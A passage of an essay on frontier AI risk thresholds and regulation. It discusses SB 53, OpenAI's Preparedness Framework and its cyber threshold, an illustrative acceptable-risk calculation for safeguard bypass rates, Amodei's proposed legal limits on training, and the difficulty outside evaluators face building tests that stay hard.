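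California's governor, Gavin Newsom, raised a related objection in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill than SB 53. He said it singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering whether anyone used them in high-risk settings. Thresholds for extreme abilities also miss some harms. For example, the families suing OpenAI over their children's suicides don't allege that ChatGPT had any extraordinary ability.

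Those who favour thresholds reply that developers can measure a model's abilities before release but can only guess how many attackers there will be. Low ability is also strong evidence of safety, provided the testers tried hard enough. If experts with good tools can't get a model to break into a protected network, an ordinary criminal probably can't either.

That reassurance no longer applies to cyberattacks with the strongest models. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, called the Critical cyber threshold extremely high. About 16 months after publishing that version, OpenAI could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the threshold. Once a model passes a threshold, its safety depends on the safeguards, and the same critique found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for them.

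According to the same critique, this kind of misuse is relatively low-stakes if a model runs only on its developer's servers, because the developer would probably notice small-scale misuse first and could withdraw the model. This is a good argument for keeping such models on those servers. But withdrawing the model doesn't help if someone has stolen the weights, or if an agent does irreparable damage in its first serious incident.

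### How likely may a catastrophe be?

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk but gave no acceptable probability. SB 53 doesn't give one either. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1bn in damage, in a single incident. By contrast, HSE's limit for industrial disasters of about that size includes a frequency of once in 5,000 years.

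To see what a similar limit would require of a model, suppose 1,000 people a year try to use it for an attack that could kill 50 people, and one in 100 of those who get past the safeguards succeeds. If q is the chance that a person gets past the safeguards, the expected number of successful attacks a year is 1,000 × q × 1/100, or 10q. To keep this below 1 in 5,000, q must be below 1 in 50,000. By the 3/n rule, the developer would need about 150,000 independent attempts to defeat the safeguards, all unsuccessful, to support that claim.

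The calculation also shows why developers avoid stating a number. Nobody knows whether ten people or 1,000 would try, and the requirement differs a hundredfold between the two. A company could choose convenient assumptions and announce that its model met the limit. Attackers also learn from one another, so 150,000 failed attempts this year may be weak evidence that attempts will fail next year.

A company that releases a Critical model has still accepted some probability of disaster, whether or not it writes the figure down. In a 2024 paper, *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed a sensible compromise. Companies would state how much risk is acceptable and use that figure to help choose their capability thresholds. They wouldn't base release decisions mainly on risk estimates until those estimates became more reliable. Outsiders could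 then at least dispute the assumptions.

### Limits from outside

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes a general pause but asked for legal limits in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants developers of the most advanced models to carry out mandatory risk assessments, submit to outside testing and let evaluators into their laboratories. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and a developer that trained a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

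David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. Anthropic could afford the evaluators more easily than a start-up could. A revenue limit like the one in SB 53 would exempt small companies, but that would include any with a very dangerous model. A company's interest in a rule doesn't make the rule wrong, and Amodei's rule would at least take some decisions away from companies that profit from them.

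The plan would still need a definition of "risky" training, and officials would have to decide how much evidence they need to block it. If they must show that a catastrophe is likely, they may never be able to act in time. But if a developer must show that a catastrophe is very unlikely, officials could stop almost any advanced model, because nobody can yet prove this about such a model. Amodei's waiting period avoids this problem because it applies regardless of the estimated risk.

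Outside evaluators would also need secure facilities, as AISI's July test showed, and tests that remain difficult as models improve. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, but the Astra models solved it the first time it was used, much sooner than the institute had expected. If the next model improves by as much, 90 days won't be long enough to build a harder test, so evaluators will have to start before they know what they will be testing.
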